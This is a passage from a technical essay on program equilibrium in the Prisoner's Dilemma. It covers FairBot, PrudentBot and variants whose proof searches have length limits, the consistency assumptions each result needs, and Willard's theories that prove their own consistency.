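Soundness doesn't protect a program that checks the wrong fact about its opponent. JustBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. An opponent that cooperates only with programs whose code is exactly FairBot's can exploit JustBot, because JustBot cooperates while the opponent defects.

Duclaux and colleagues describe a similar failure in programs that cannot read their opponent's code. Their version of FairBot_k is given a probability for each possible opponent. It adds up the probabilities of those it can prove would cooperate if they knew its code, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and the probabilities are 95% for CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and 5% for DefectBot. FairBot_k cooperates and is exploited if the opponent is DefectBot,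 even though all its proofs are correct.

### PrudentBot

FairBot_k cooperates with CooperateBot when k is large and gets 2, although it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think that a good program should defect here. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't. Even so, people with colds don't feel obliged to spread the virus in return.

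PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The second condition has to mention a third program. Suppose a modal agent bases its choice only on what PA proves about its opponent's action against it. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent then has the same information about FairBot as about CooperateBot, so it treats them alike. Barasz and colleagues use this to show that no such agent can both provably cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

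The second condition also needs the stronger theory. FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot only when their proof searches fail, and PA, if consistent, cannot prove that those searches fail. If PrudentBot checked both conditions in PA, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy.

### A longer limit instead of a stronger theory

With length limits, PrudentBot can make both checks in T. PrudentBot_{k,m} searches for a proof of length at most k that its opponent cooperates with it, and a proof of length at most m that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Here m is a function of k with a short definition, which keeps the program's code short. As before, r is an overhead that grows only with lg k.

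1. PrudentBot_{k,m} cooperates with DefectBot only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. Con_T(k + r) rules this out, so it implies that PrudentBot_{k,m} defects against DefectBot, regardless of m.
2. T has a proof of Con_T(k + r), if only by checking every string. If m is large enough to cover this proof and the step in line 1, a copy's second search succeeds.
3. T can prove line 2 for all k at once. If there is no contradiction of at most k + r symbols, checking every string gives the proof. If there is one, T has a short proof of every short sentence.
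4. So when two copies meet, a proof of at most k symbols that they cooperate is enough to make them do so. T proves this for all k, and by the bounded Löb's theorem they cooperate for all large k.

Each copy must prove that the other's search up to k fails, but not that its search up to m fails, so both can use the same m as long as it is large compared with k. For k = 1,000 and an alphabet of 50 symbols, an exhaustive check covers about 10^1699 strings. If T could prove Con_T(k) in about k³ symbols, m could be close to a billion.

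Duclaux and colleagues give their PrudentBot one limit k for both checks, so the outcome when it plays its copy depends on an open question: whether T can prove within k symbols that a search up to k fails. If T cannot do this in any of the open cases, their PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs they test it on, including itself. Using a separate, larger limit m for one of the checks avoids that question.

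Barasz and colleagues claimed that all their theorems hold for programs with limits on proof length if the parameters are chosen well. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* leaves open whether existing results in logic are enough to show this for every modal agent. For PrudentBot's cooperation with its copy, the claim holds if each of the program's two checks has its own limit, but remains open if both checks share one.

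A larger m also lets PrudentBot_{k,m} cooperate with more opponents. To cooperate with a FairBot whose limit is j, it must prove that a search up to j fails, and if T is consistent, that proof takes at least j^ε symbols for some ε > 0. So it defects against FairBots whose limits are too far above m. Barasz and colleagues state that, even without length limits, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with some variants of FairBot that need sufficiently strong consistency assumptions.

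The blog post *yet more modal combat* proposes a program that needs no third program for comparison. It cooperates if a strong theory proves that its opponent cooperates with it and a weak theory does not, and defects otherwise. The post suggests that one theory with a short and a much longer length limit could replace the two theories, because the long search can prove that the short one fails by checking every string within the short limit. A commenter pointed out that a FairBot can cooperate with this program only if the FairBot's theory proves the weak theory consistent. If the weak theory is PA and the FairBot also uses PA, both programs defect. With length limits, the FairBot needs a limit large enough to prove that the short search fails.

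### What PrudentBot's caution assumes

A halting opponent can exploit PrudentBot_{k,m} only if the first search finds a proof of a false statement, so increasing m does not make the program easier to exploit. But its defection against CooperateBot depends on the second search failing. If that search found a proof of at most m symbols that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, a slightly longer proof would derive a contradiction. The conclusion that the program defects therefore needs finite consistency up to slightly more than m.

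The original PrudentBot needs more than that. For example, if it used U in place of PA, it would make its second check in U + Con(U). But U proves its own inconsistency, so U + Con(U) proves everything, including that CooperateBot defects, and PrudentBot would therefore cooperate with CooperateBot. The version with two limits searches only U. If U is consistent, this version finds no proof that CooperateBot defects, so it defects against CooperateBot. Replacing the stronger theory with a longer limit weakens the assumption from the consistency of T + Con(T) to finite consistency of T.

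The table collects the assumptions. "No contradiction up to n" means that Con_T(n) is true, and small overheads are left out.

| Conclusion | Assumption about T |
|---|---|
| Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate, for large k | none |
| DIMCID defects against every program, for large k | none |
| Two copies of PrudentBot_{k,m} cooperate, for large k and suitable m | none |
| The bounded Gödel sentence G_k has no proof of at most k symbols | no contradiction up to k + ℰ(k) |
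| A halting opponent X does not exploit FairBot_k | no contradiction up to k + R, where R symbols prove that X defects |
| FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates when they meet | no contradiction up to k + ℰ(k), and T treats C and D alike |
| PrudentBot_{k,m} defects against CooperateBot | no contradiction up to m |
| PrudentBot without limits defects against CooperateBot | T + Con(T) is consistent |
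| The chicken rule finds no proof that the agent avoids an action | consistency |
| If T proves □_k φ, then φ has a proof of at most k symbols | consistency |
| If T proves □φ, then φ has a proof | Σ1-soundness |
| If FairBot_k cooperates, its opponent halts and cooperates | no false halting claim with a proof of at most k symbols; for all k, Σ1-soundness |

### Grounds for assuming consistency

T cannot justify these assumptions by itself. It proves every finite consistency statement, but it would also prove them if it were inconsistent, so a designer needs some other reason to rely on T.

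One reason is that PA describes the ordinary natural numbers. Duclaux and colleagues argue that these numbers satisfy every axiom of their theory and that the rules of proof preserve truth, so every theorem is true. This is full soundness, which is more than any row of the table requires. They also checked the argument in Lean, which guards against mistakes in the reasoning. But Lean's logic is much stronger than PA, so anyone who doubts PA has even more reason to doubt Lean's.

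Other theories can also prove PA's consistency. The standard set theory ZF does, but it assumes far more than PA. Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof uses a weak theory together with induction along the infinite ordinal ε₀, a principle that PA cannot prove. The combined theory does not contain all of PA, so the proof can add some support for people who find this kind of induction clearer than induction for arbitrarily complex formulas.

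A third reason is that nobody has found a contradiction in PA despite long use. Mathematicians have examined only a tiny fraction of possible proofs, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^34 strings of length 20. But they have examined the arguments that seemed most likely to matter, including ones meant to expose paradoxes, so their failure to find a contradiction is better evidence than finding none in the same number of random strings.

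This track record supports consistency much better than it supports Σ1-soundness. If PA is consistent, mathematicians using U for the last century would have found no contradiction in it either, even though U is wrong about which programs halt. A designer who relies only on the track record therefore has a reason to prefer programs with proof-length limits, and opponents that are sure to halt, because conclusions about them mostly need consistency rather than Σ1-soundness.

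### Theories that prove their own consistency

Some theories avoid Gödel's second incompleteness theorem because they are too weak for its proof to apply to them. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, calls a theory self-justifying if it proves its own consistency under some method of proof and is in fact consistent.

The diagonal lemma makes it easy to add to any suitable theory an axiom that amounts to "this theory, including this axiom, proves no contradiction". Adding such an axiom to PA produces an inconsistent theory, because the extended theory proves its own consistency and still satisfies the conditions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Willard looks for theories weak enough to remain consistent when they include such an axiom.

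These theories can express addition and multiplication as relations between three numbers, such as "x times y is z". But they lack some of the usual axioms that an operation always has a result. The table lists the main possibilities and limits Willard describes.

| What the theory takes as axioms | Can it prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|
| x + 1, x + y and x · y always exist | not for semantic tableaux, in natural theories of this kind |
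| x + 1 and x + y always exist | some theories can for semantic tableaux, but not for ordinary proofs |
| x + 1 always exists | not for ordinary proofs |
| none of these | some theories can even for ordinary proofs |

Ordinary proofs here are those that use modus ponens. The semantic tableaux method looks for a contradiction by breaking formulas into their parts, without modus ponens. The limit for ordinary proofs comes from a theorem that Robert Solovay obtained by combining work of Pudlák with methods of Edward Nelson, Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris. The theorem applies to theories in which x + 1 always exists and the relations for addition and multiplication have their usual algebraic properties.

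Multiplication matters because writing the digits of one proof's code after those of another gives a number roughly as large as the product of the two codes. A theory that does not prove that products exist may therefore be unable to prove that any two proofs combine into a longer one. Gödel's and Löb's arguments both need distribution, which depends on proving that proofs combine in this way.

A theory that is weak in this way can still prove facts about particular computations. Many of Willard's systems prove all of PA's theorems of the form "every number passes a certain mechanical test", once these are translated into the language of relations. But depending on the system, they cannot prove that any two numbers have a sum or a product, or even that every number has a successor.

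This would also limit a program that searches for proofs in other ways. The argument that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate relies on combining proofs by modus ponens and reasoning about the result, so it does not carry over directly to a theory that cannot prove that such combined proofs exist. In a system without modus ponens, the program also cannot use an earlier theorem as an intermediate step. Willard gives this as a reason for making consistency an axiom, because only axioms can serve as intermediate steps in such a system.

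The axiom also gives a designer no new evidence that the theory is consistent. Willard describes it as the system's almost instinctive faith in its own consistency, which is less than a proof. Many inconsistent theories contain the same kind of axiom, so a designer still needs an argument from outside the theory.
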